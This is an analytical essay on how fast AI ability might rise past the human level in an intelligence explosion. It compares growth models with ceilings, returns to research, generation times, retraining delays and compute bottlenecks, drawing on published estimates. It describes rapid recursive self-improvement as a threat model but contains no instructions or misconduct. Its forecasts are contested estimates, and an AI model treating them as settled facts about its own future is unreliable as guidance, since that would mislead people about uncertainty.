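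Ge and colleagues also thought continued exponential growth was plausible, and wrote that data alone could not rule out either possibility. The logistic equation shows why. Under a ceiling of 1,000, a system at 10 grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. A ceiling distant enough to slow growth only late also leaves almost no trace in the data until then.

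A Gompertz ceiling should be easier to detect, since at 1,000 it would cut the growth rate by a third over the first tenfold gain. A steady growth rate over that range would be some evidence against such a ceiling, but it would not be conclusive, because companies have been spending more on computing power and research every year, which could hide a slowdown.

Ge and colleagues also suggest why growth might look exponential for a long time and then stop. They treat a model's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They prove that when several such curves are multiplied, with their bends evenly spaced, growth is exponential until the first bend, weakens as one technology after another levels off, and ends after the last bend. The airspeed record followed a similar pattern. According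 to Astral Codex Ten, propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, and the record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had reason to pay for anything faster.

Their formula for the middle period implies that the growth rate is proportional to the square root of the number of orders of magnitude left. If the whole climb falls in that period and the ceiling is at 1,000, getting from 1 to 100 takes 5.84, between the logistic and the Gompertz times. This assumes that the list of technologies is complete. If researchers invent another in time, the ceiling rises and the climb is shorter.

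For people who distrust every model of AI progress, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Counting from 2019, that means another seven years, with a 22% chance of less than two. If ability were at the human level today and doubled every year, it would reach 128 times the human level in seven years, just past the threshold. But the rule is only for people who know nothing else about the trend, and it gives no information about how high the ceiling is.

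### Slow climbs with no ceiling

Now remove the ceiling altogether. Economists often write growth as

dA/dt = g·A^p,

where the growth exponent p says how strongly the rate of progress depends on the ability already reached. (Ord calls it r.) At p = 1 growth is exponential. Above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and below 1 each is slower. Whatever p is, the system starts at the same speed, because 1 raised to any power is 1. For every value except p = 1, the time from 1 to 100 is

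T = (1/g) × (100^(1 − p) − 1)/(1 − p).

The table also gives the result in years for a system that, when it is at the human level, is growing fast enough to double its ability in a year. The second column assumes that effort is proportional to ability, as in Bostrom's equation.

| p | How resistance changes with ability | Time from 1 to 100, in units of 1/g | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Rises with its square | about 5,000 | 7,200 |
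| 0 | Rises in proportion | 99 | 143 |
| 0.5 | Rises with its square root | 18 | 26 |
| 1 | Stays the same | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | Falls in proportion | 0.99 | 1.4 |

All five systems improve at the same speed at the human level, so an observer who looked only at that level could not tell them apart. Yet one takes less than a year and a half to become a hundred times as able as a human, while another takes longer than recorded history.

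Tumours are an example of growth with p below 1. If only the cells on the surface of a ball of tissue can divide, growth is proportional to the surface area, and so to the volume to the power 2/3. With p = 2/3, the climb takes 10.9. Nothing limits the final size of such a tumour, but as it gets bigger, a shrinking share of its cells contributes to further growth. A research field could behave the same way if most of its workers were maintaining what they had already built.

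In the logistic model, lowering the ceiling from infinity to 101 doubles the length of takeoff. With no ceiling, lowering p from 2 to −1 makes takeoff 5,000 times as long. Even lowering p from 1 to 0.5 makes it almost four times as long, which is a larger effect than a logistic ceiling has unless the ceiling is extremely close to the threshold.

### Height and speed are separate questions

Multiplying g·A^p by the logistic bracket, (1 − A/K), combines the two parts. Two values of p and two ceilings then give four cases, with times again in units of 1/g.

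| | Fast climb (p = 2) | Slow climb (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Distant ceiling (K = 1,000) | Reaches 100 after 0.99 | Reaches 100 after 104 |
| Low ceiling (K = 10) | Reaches 9 after 1.3, never reaches 100 | Reaches 9 after 22, never reaches 100 |

People who expect an intelligence explosion usually mean the top-left case. In the top-right case, AI also far surpasses humans, but this takes 150 years at the pace in the previous table. Paul Allen's "complexity brake" could make progress this slow even if intelligence were nowhere near a limit. In the bottom-left case, progress is very fast for a year or two and then stalls at a few times the human level.

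*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues for the bottom row. The essay grants that a limit would come "a bit too late for us" if it took effect only after AI had used up all the resources of the universe. Its author therefore accepts the reply's reasoning about distant ceilings and disagrees only about where the ceiling is.

Evidence that the ceiling is far away therefore helps to rule out the bottom row, but it gives no reason to prefer the left-hand column to the right. Preferring the left-hand column requires evidence about p, or more generally about f(A) between the human level and the threshold.

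A nearby ceiling also adds proportionally less time when the climb is faster. A ceiling at 101 lengthens takeoff by 9% if p = 2, by 100% if p = 1, and by 370% if p = 0. With p = 2, an unhindered system at 100 would improve 10,000 times as fast as it did at the human level. The ceiling cuts that speed by a factor of 101, but the system still improves 99 times as fast as at the start. The finite list of software tricks gives a similar result. If the AI does the searching, so that research effort grows with its ability, a ceiling at 1,000 lengthens the climb only from 0.99 to 1.18.

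If p is above 1 and there is no ceiling, ability becomes infinite in a finite time. With p = 2, it reaches 100 after 0.99 units of time and passes every finite level before 1.00. No real system can do that, and critics sometimes treat this as a reason to reject the model.

Ord replies that hardly anyone who uses such models believes that ability will actually become infinite. Exponential growth describes many processes well until they level off, and faster-than-exponential growth could do the same. If the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the model might fit for only a short time but still fit over "a very large range of capabilities". For example, with p = 2 and a logistic ceiling at a million, the rate of growth stays within 10% of the model's prediction from 1 to 100,000. The model fails soon afterwards, but by then ability is a thousand times the threshold.

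This is an argument for using such a model, but it doesn't show that the model is true of AI. Ord suggests representing a plateau by subtracting a damping term from the growth law. The term is close to zero at the start and stays smaller than the growth term until the plateau. The Gompertz curve fits that description, since its damping term is zero at the human level. Yet with a ceiling of 1,000, damping has already removed a third of the growth by the time ability reaches 10. The faster-than-exponential model can hold as far as S only if the damping stays small the whole way.

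Ord also warns that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law, returns measured over a limited range can't show whether growth would continue to infinity. A takeoff forecast needs only the returns up to S, where the integral stops. But researchers can measure returns only at levels of ability that AI has already reached, and most of the climb from 1 to 100 is above those levels.

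## Diminishing returns that begin near the human level

AI could be slow to get from H to S even if the ceiling is far away. Thorstad makes the fullest case for expecting this. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. Most of his reasons for expecting growth to slow would apply even if intelligence had no upper limit.

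### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish swim near the surface and are easily fooled. The remaining fish are deeper and warier, so a catch that once took minutes eventually takes days or weeks.

Economists have found diminishing returns to research in many fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Developed countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law, but keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

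Human scientists have to spend more and more years learning what others have already found, but AI researchers might avoid this cause of the decline because machines are good at storing knowledge. Thorstad thinks the main cause, however, is that any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first, which leaves harder ones for whoever comes next. This may not matter much if a field needs only a few more steps, but over many orders of magnitude, even a small decline at each step compounds into a large one.

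Thorstad also argues that extra computing power yields a less than proportional gain in performance. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, performance improved only linearly as the computing power used grew exponentially. If intelligence behaves like this, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

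### Benthall's rising resistance

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, puts a similar worry into Bostrom's equation by letting resistance rise with ability, as effort does:

dA/dt = (aA + b) / (cA + d).

Here aA is the effort the system puts into improving itself, b is the effort people add, and c and d set the resistance. Once A is large, b and d hardly matter and the rate of improvement settles at a/c. Ability then grows linearly, however hard the system works on itself.

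Benthall argues that resistance would rise because a system would find the easy improvements first and have to search harder for the rest. He calls this "not a decisive argument", and it can't be one, because he assumed how resistance grows with ability without measuring it. If resistance rose only with the square root of ability, growth would speed up instead of settling at a constant rate.

Benthall then looks at one task, prediction, to see whether resistance would be high. A system can predict better by calculating more exactly or faster, by starting from better assumptions, or by getting better data. Its calculations can't become more exact than perfect, or run faster than the hardware allows. He thinks a system can't improve its starting assumptions by thought alone, because any good reason to change them would have to come from data. Data comes from the outside world, and how hard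 it is to get depends on the world as well as on the system.

Benthall's points about exactness and speed concern ceilings. They don't show that resistance is high near the human level, because he doesn't estimate how far above it those ceilings lie. His point about data is stronger, since collecting data could become harder near the human level, but whether it does would also have to be measured.

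### What changes when AI does the research

Economists have a standard way to describe ideas that get harder to find, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β).

A is now the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β is above zero and measures how quickly progress gets harder, the effect Thorstad compares to fishing. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that a given number of researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

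If the number of researchers stays fixed, A grows more slowly than an exponential, just as Thorstad expects. But suppose AI systems do the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The workforce is then L = C·A, where C is the amount of computing power. Ord puts this into the equation and gets

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β).

With C fixed, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. The growth exponent, p = 1 + λ − β, differs from r but exceeds 1 under the same condition.

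Eth and Davidson, in their report for Forethought, use an example to show that progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of research each improvement takes. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so that the same computers can run two AIs. Suppose every doubling takes 50% more papers than the last. The second doubling takes three papers, which two AIs write in a month and a half. The seventh takes more than 11 times as many papers as the first, but 64 AIs now write them and finish in 11 days. If every doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the seventh takes 729 times as many as the first, and the 64 AIs need almost two years.

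Thorstad is right that a small decline compounds, but the workforce compounds too. In this example, progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice the work of the one before.

The history of chips is well on the other side of that line. In 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last. An eighteenfold rise is 4.2 doublings, so transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which is an r of 5. Eth and Davidson report similar figures for computing power per dollar, about 7 in general and 5 for AI chips, though they warn that these may be too high because manufacturers also learned from practice and from making more chips. Thorstad uses this evidence to show that chip research got harder, but it also shows that it got harder slowly. If better chips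 had supplied the research effort, progress would have sped up.

Thorstad's other argument, about performance, could still support his conclusion. Nobody knows how much better at research a machine becomes when its computing power doubles. The equation doesn't depend on the answer because it counts copies. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, even if none of them is more intelligent, and λ accounts for researchers hindering one another. Ord points out that a model of efficiency therefore describes a "labour explosion", which produces a vast number of researchers who may be no more intelligent than the first. He thinks the model may still give a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent if that produced greater gains.

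### Estimates of r

Estimating r does not require knowing λ and β separately. If software and the research workforce both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of the workforce. This equals the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

The best data come from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of authors publishing on the subject and got a median r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve large logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson argue that such figures leave out gains in what AI systems can do and improvements that developers make after the main training run. Including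 either might double r. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

Five months later, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gave a lower estimate of r. Davidson and Houlden also start from 1.4. They double it because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then multiply it by 1.45 for improvements after training, which gives about 4. They lower this to 3 because researchers in their scenario no longer get more computing power for experiments each year, and then to 1.7 because researchers would also stop getting ever larger computers that nobody had yet tried to find good algorithms for. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because they expect some of the easy ideas to be gone before AI takes over the research. The result is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60% that r is above 1.

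The 1.4 was measured, and Davidson and Houlden also based the size of the cut to 1.7 on data, because OpenAI had found that the computing power needed to train to a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months instead of every nine. The other steps rest more on judgement, and each changes r by more than 0.2, the gap between the final answer and the dividing line. Without the allowance for improvements after training, for example, the same steps would give about 0.8. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill also find that r is likely to be above 1 but very uncertain. They think the data are weak and the model may be wrong, and that well-chosen experiments would do more to settle the matter than further estimates of the same kind.

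### Efficiency and capability

The model may be wrong to assume that enough poor researchers can substitute for a good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so builds a model in which numbers alone are not enough.

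AI research in this model consists of many tasks, and slow progress on some holds back the rest. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks quickly but still have to wait for people to do the others. Improving only capability leaves a fixed number of AI workers to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own returns to research, and growth keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. In the long run, the lower of the two determines the pace of growth.

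Tadepalli estimates r for software efficiency by dividing its growth, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth of research staff, 0.86 a year, which gives 1.07. The 0.92 combines four estimates that differ widely. The highest, 1.17, comes from falling prices for running AI models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The lowest, 0.09, comes from a study that retrained old designs with and without later inventions. Nearly all the gains in that study grew with the scale of the computation, and the estimate counts only the small part that did not. Used alone, the highest estimate would give an r of about 1.4 and the lowest would give 0.1.

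Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Long tasks are rarer than short ones, and from the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the horizon doubles. After adjusting for the part of this progress that came from bigger computers, and for how much unfinished tasks hold up the others, Tadepalli gets returns of 3.45.

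| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software, with adjustments | none given | about 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | Cost of running and training AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Tadepalli, capability | METR's time horizon | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

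Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the uncertainty ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the sets, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

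This partly supports Thorstad, because diminishing returns could stop the acceleration at once, and one of the most careful recent models leaves open whether they will. But its results don't support a strong presumption against acceleration. The model omits experiments that need computing power, which could slow progress. It could also understate acceleration, because if AI became much better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model would count that only as an efficiency gain on one more task.

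### How r falls as a ceiling approaches

Eth and Davidson explain that software must have a limit when the hardware is fixed, because a given set of computers can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best. Once software reaches that limit, r is zero, because research can't improve the software further. They say it's unclear how fast r falls before then, but that the further off the limit is, the more likely r is to be above 1 when AI takes over the research.

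Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles, reaching zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1, the point at which progress stops accelerating, after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. If the ceiling is eleven orders of magnitude above the first AI systems that can do all the research, this happens after fewer than two orders of magnitude of progress. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their assumption could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Tadepalli's model instead keeps returns constant at every level of technology.

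A ceiling that lowers r from the first doubling slows early progress only slightly, so it does little to undermine the reply's third premise. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, a hundredfold gain in software takes about 2% longer with a ceiling eleven orders of magnitude up than with r fixed at 1.2, and about 4% longer with a ceiling six orders of magnitude up. The starting value of r matters far more. If r stayed at 3.6, the hundredfold gain would take 4.5 times as long as the first doubling, and if r stayed at 0.4, it would take 19 times as long.

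In their work, though, the ceiling also lowers r before takeoff. They subtract 0.5 from r on the assumption that today's software has about ten orders of magnitude left to gain. If it had only five, the same method would subtract about 1, and r would already be down to 0.7 when AI took over the research. Some of the slowing from a ceiling can therefore happen before AI reaches the human level, and someone who looks only at the climb from H to S would miss it.

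### Yudkowsky's return curves

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed making this dispute less vague by having everyone with a view on the intelligence explosion write down a curve for how much improvement a given amount of thought would produce. People could then check the curves against history and rule some out. Yudkowsky expected an explosion, and drew on evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth.

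The estimates of r are a simple version of this project, and they make it possible to compare curves that people have proposed in other terms. Suppose resistance in Bostrom's equation is proportional to A^m. The total effort needed to reach a high level A is then roughly proportional to A^(m + 1), so if no effort is duplicated,

r = 1/(m + 1).

| How resistance changes with ability | m | r |
|---|---|---|
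| Falls in proportion (Bostrom's fastest case) | −1 | no limit |
| Stays the same | 0 | 1 |
| Rises in proportion (Benthall) | 1 | 0.5 |

Historical evidence weighs against the first and last of these. Benthall's curve implies that total effort must quadruple each time ability doubles, which corresponds to an r of 0.5. That is below the central estimate for every kind of software that Epoch AI studied, although the widest ranges include it.

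In Bostrom's example, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. This requires resistance to fall. To support that assumption, Bostrom asks the reader to suppose that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, broadly in line with Moore's law. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, and concludes that resistance was rising rather than falling.

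The objection is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow for hardware. Although the effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, resistance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed for one more unit of ability, and later doublings added far more transistors than early ones. If ability is measured in transistors, resistance fell more than a hundred-thousandfold between 1971 and 2014, nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's case against him therefore depends on intelligence growing much more slowly than transistor counts. That is plausible, but checking it would require a measure of intelligence that both sides accept.

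Yudkowsky's proposal also faces this problem, because historical evidence can rule out a curve only after people agree on what its axes measure. For example, the returns to research on chess programs are 0.8 when measured by the computing power needed for a given standard of play, but a different measure of progress would give a different number.

### Measuring part of the climb

Ord's warning about returns measured over a limited range applies to every estimate of r, because stronger returns later can make up for weak returns over one stretch, and strong returns may not last. He treats returns above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as limited evidence against it, and he suggests also watching how returns change over time. He notes that the long-run outcome in these models is extremely sensitive to small differences in returns near 1, while measurements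 of AI progress are rough. Most of the central estimates in the table are close enough to 1 for this to matter.

The warning is correct, but it weakens forecasts of takeoff less than one might expect, because takeoff ends at S. Ord gives an example in which ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Ability then grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which shows that rising growth rates need not lead to infinity by any fixed date. Ability would still pass a hundred times its starting level in under ten months.

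For the same reason, whether r is just above or just below 1 matters less than the debate suggests. With Davidson and Houlden's middle value for the effect of extra labour, a hundredfold gain in software takes 6.3 times as long as the first doubling if r is 1.1, where progress accelerates without limit, and 7.1 times as long if r is 0.9, where progress keeps slowing down. How long the first doubling takes matters more. Davidson and Houlden expect software to improve about eight times as fast once AI can do all the research, with a range from twice to 32 times. In their simulations, there is a 60% chance that software improvements alone produce at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in one year, and a 20% chance that they produce at least ten.

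For takeoff to last for decades, as Thorstad's objection requires, r would therefore have to be far below 1, or fall steeply soon after AI passed the human level. Current data don't rule this out. Epoch AI's figures for image recognition describe people improving systems that were much less able than themselves. METR's time horizon is based on tasks that take people at most 16 hours, so Tadepalli has to assume that longer tasks follow the same pattern. Nobody has yet measured returns over most of the range from H to S, where AI systems would be the researchers and the easy improvements might be gone.

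Thorstad criticised Chalmers for relying on a single favourable case from the early days of computing. Every estimate of r shares some of this weakness, as does the evidence from drugs, crops and chips. AI companies are well placed to help because they increasingly use AI in their own research. If they published how much work people and AI put into each improvement, and how much each improvement cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, outsiders could see whether r was falling as AI moved past the human level.

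## Limits on the speed of improvement

Even if returns to research stayed high all the way from H to S, each improvement would still take time, because someone has to run the experiments, train the new model and find out whether it works. These delays limit how fast ability can rise, so they can lengthen a takeoff even when the ceiling is far above the current level.

Ord distinguishes two forms of speed limit, neither of which ever stops ability from rising. If ability can gain at most a fixed number of units a year, its graph approaches a straight line. If it can grow by at most a fixed percentage a year, the graph approaches an exponential.

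### Growth that comes in rounds

The growth equations in the models above treat improvement as continuous, as if a system became slightly better at research every instant and used the gain at once. In practice, an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord compares this delay to the one in audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, which may be months in AI development.

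Whether growth is continuous or comes in discrete generations matters most when growth is fastest. Suppose a system of ability A, starting at 1, gains A² in each generation. If growth is continuous (the p = 2 case), ability becomes infinite after one generation, so takeoff is over before the first successor exists. If growth comes in rounds, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, passing 100 in the fourth round and never becoming infinite. With six-month generations, takeoff lasts two years instead of six months.

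Ord proves that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for ability to become infinite by a definite date:

- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to an infinite total.

If generation times shrink too slowly to have a finite total, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so ability is still finite on that date, however large each finite gain is. If the gains have a finite total, ability has a ceiling. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains don't, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and ability has by then passed every level.

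Two of Ord's examples show how sharp the line is between improvement that makes ability infinite and improvement that doesn't. In the first, the generations last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each one multiplies ability by 2^A. Ability never becomes infinite, because the generation times have no finite total. In the second, the nth generation lasts 1/n^1.01, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to ability, yet ability does become infinite.

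But whether a system's ability ever becomes infinite has little to do with how soon AI would far surpass people. If the first generation lasts a year and ability starts at 1, the system whose ability stays finite passes 100 in its third generation, after 22 months, while the one whose ability becomes infinite takes about 64 years to pass 100. Proving that infinite growth is impossible therefore does little to rule out a fast takeoff.

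### Solomonoff's doublings with a minimum length

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. A minimum generation time would matter a great deal in Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which the first doubling takes 24 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Minimum time per doubling | Seven doublings (128-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
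|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 months | 48 months |
| 1 month | 48.5 months | 61.5 months |
| 3 months | 54 months | 93 months |
| 6 months | 66 months | 144 months |

A minimum of one month per doubling has no effect until the sixth doubling, when the system is already 32 times its starting speed, so it delays the 128-fold gain by less than a month. A six-month minimum takes effect at the fourth doubling and adds a year and a half to the same gain. Over twenty doublings, it triples the total time. A speed limit, like a ceiling, matters only if it takes effect within the range of improvement that someone cares about.

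A nearby ceiling slows a fast takeoff proportionally less than a slow one, but a minimum generation time slows it proportionally more. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before and the first takes six months, seven doublings take 12 months with no minimum and 42 months with a six-month minimum, which is 3.5 times as long. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the same minimum makes seven doublings take 1.4 times as long.

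The table is also based on exactly one doubling per round. With three-month rounds, a system that improved by 10% each time would need 49 rounds, or just over 12 years, to become a hundred times as capable. One that doubled each time would need seven rounds, or 21 months, and one that improved tenfold would need two, or six months. Calculating a minimum length for takeoff therefore requires knowing how much each generation can gain as well as the minimum time it takes.

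Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might have four phases. At first, ability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI does more of the work, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Once generations are as short as possible, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, ability levels off near a ceiling. This sequence assumes that each generation multiplies ability by about the same factor.

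Takeoff during the third phase could therefore be very fast even if growth cannot keep accelerating. Ord points out that research at ten times the human pace would fit a decade of progress into every year, and would bring many of the dangers of an explosion even if the shape of the growth curve did not change.

### How short a generation can be

The minimum time for one round of improvement depends on what the AI is improving. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, to months for better training methods, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest kinds of improvement are also the most limited. A model that keeps rewriting its own instructions and tools may perform better for a while, but the underlying model stays the same, so the gains probably run out quickly.

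Speeding up one part of a round of improvement can save at most the time that part takes. Suppose a company spends nine months on research and three on training for each new model. If AI did the research instantly, the round would take three months instead of twelve, and more capable AI researchers could shorten it further only by speeding up the training.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this problem, assuming that training runs initially take about three months. It concludes that retraining slows the acceleration but doesn't prevent it, because developers can use better methods to shorten training instead of making the model more capable. If software would have to double five times for the pace of progress to double without retraining, it has to double six times with retraining, because the extra doubling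 is spent on halving the training time. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme case, where one doubling of software would have been enough, two are needed.

That calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also models a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while a training run still takes 100 days. Under middling assumptions, software then takes 16 months to become infinitely efficient, compared with five months if new methods need no retraining. If the first run takes 30 days instead, software takes ten months. A hundredfold gain would come sooner, but retraining still makes a takeoff within weeks much less likely. The estimates leave out improvements made to models after training, which might avoid some of the delay.

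In the discussion of *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a researcher from Epoch reports that training runs lengthened by about 30% a year over a decade, with recent large runs taking up to 90 days. But companies choose long runs to get more computation out of the same chips, so the trend doesn't show that runs have to be long.

Faster progress gives companies a reason to choose shorter training runs. Suppose a run has to finish by a certain date and uses the best methods available when it starts. Starting earlier allows more computation but with worse methods. If methods improve at a steady exponential rate g, the useful training in a run of length T is proportional to T·e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. The best length is about 11 months if efficiency triples every year, and about six weeks if it doubles every month. The training time that looks like a fixed minimum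 today would therefore probably fall during a takeoff, as long as companies could spread the work over enough chips.

Experiments are hard to shorten. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many excellent researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for results and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

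*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates an agent that makes progress by testing hypotheses. Greater intelligence helps the agent choose better hypotheses but doesn't shorten the tests. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 units when each took 100. Luuk assumed that test times are fixed, so the simulation can't show that they are. If they are, intelligence can remove wasted tests, but the necessary ones still take as long as before. This would slow research on drugs or new chip factories far more than research on software, where many tests take minutes.

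### Whether computing power holds research back

Even short experiments need chips, so a company's supply of chips limits how many it can run at once. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the training runs behind released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12% and 23%. Most of the rest went on running experiments, producing training data and training models that the companies never released.

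If AI systems took over AI research but the number of chips stayed the same, their progress would depend on how well more thinking could replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power limits research effort, however many researchers there are. Growth could then keep accelerating only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) considers this implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of people could set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

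Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over that period compared with researchers' pay. The more easily a company can substitute one for the other, the more it should respond by buying extra computing for each researcher. In symbols,

ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/c),

where K is research computing, L the number of staff, w their pay and c the price of computing. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more computing per person. On this result, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

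A second version of the model gave the opposite answer. If researchers need to test ideas on AI models nearly as large as the best ones, the relevant quantity is the number of such experiments, and these became more expensive because AI models grew so quickly. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

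Both estimates rest on 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and on some guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research to training computing for only one company in one year, so they assumed that it was one to three for every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Allowing for the size of training runs changed the first estimate, which should not have happened if its model were correct. The first estimate also fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently.

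An estimate of σ just below 1 would still allow very rapid progress, because the cap would be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the maximum speedup in research from unlimited AI researchers with a fixed number of chips. If labour and computing have equal weight at the start, this maximum is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). Before AI did much of the research, training efficiency was roughly tripling every year, and at that pace a hundredfold gain takes 4.2 years. Dividing 4.2 years by the maximum speedup gives the shortest time in which unlimited AI researchers could achieve the same gain, if ideas didn't get harder to find.

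| σ | Maximum speedup | Shortest time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4.2 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2.1 years |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 months |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7 weeks |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times | 36 hours |

If σ were 0.89, the maximum would be about 300 times. The important question is therefore how far σ is below 1, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are much too far apart to answer it.

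A well-known estimate of σ for American factories is about 0.7. Forethought argues that σ should be higher for AI research. The factory figures measure the effect of adding workers, not smarter or faster ones, and they come from places where the ratio of workers to machines varied only about twofold. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and run each one with fewer resources. Forethought's best guess corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1.

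In that range, the limit slows progress mainly in the later stages. With 100 times as much research labour, progress is 6 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 10 times as fast if σ is 1. With 100,000 times as much labour, it is 20 times as fast and 316 times as fast, respectively. Forethought therefore expects a shortage of computing to matter little early in an explosion, but possibly a lot after a few orders of magnitude of progress. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

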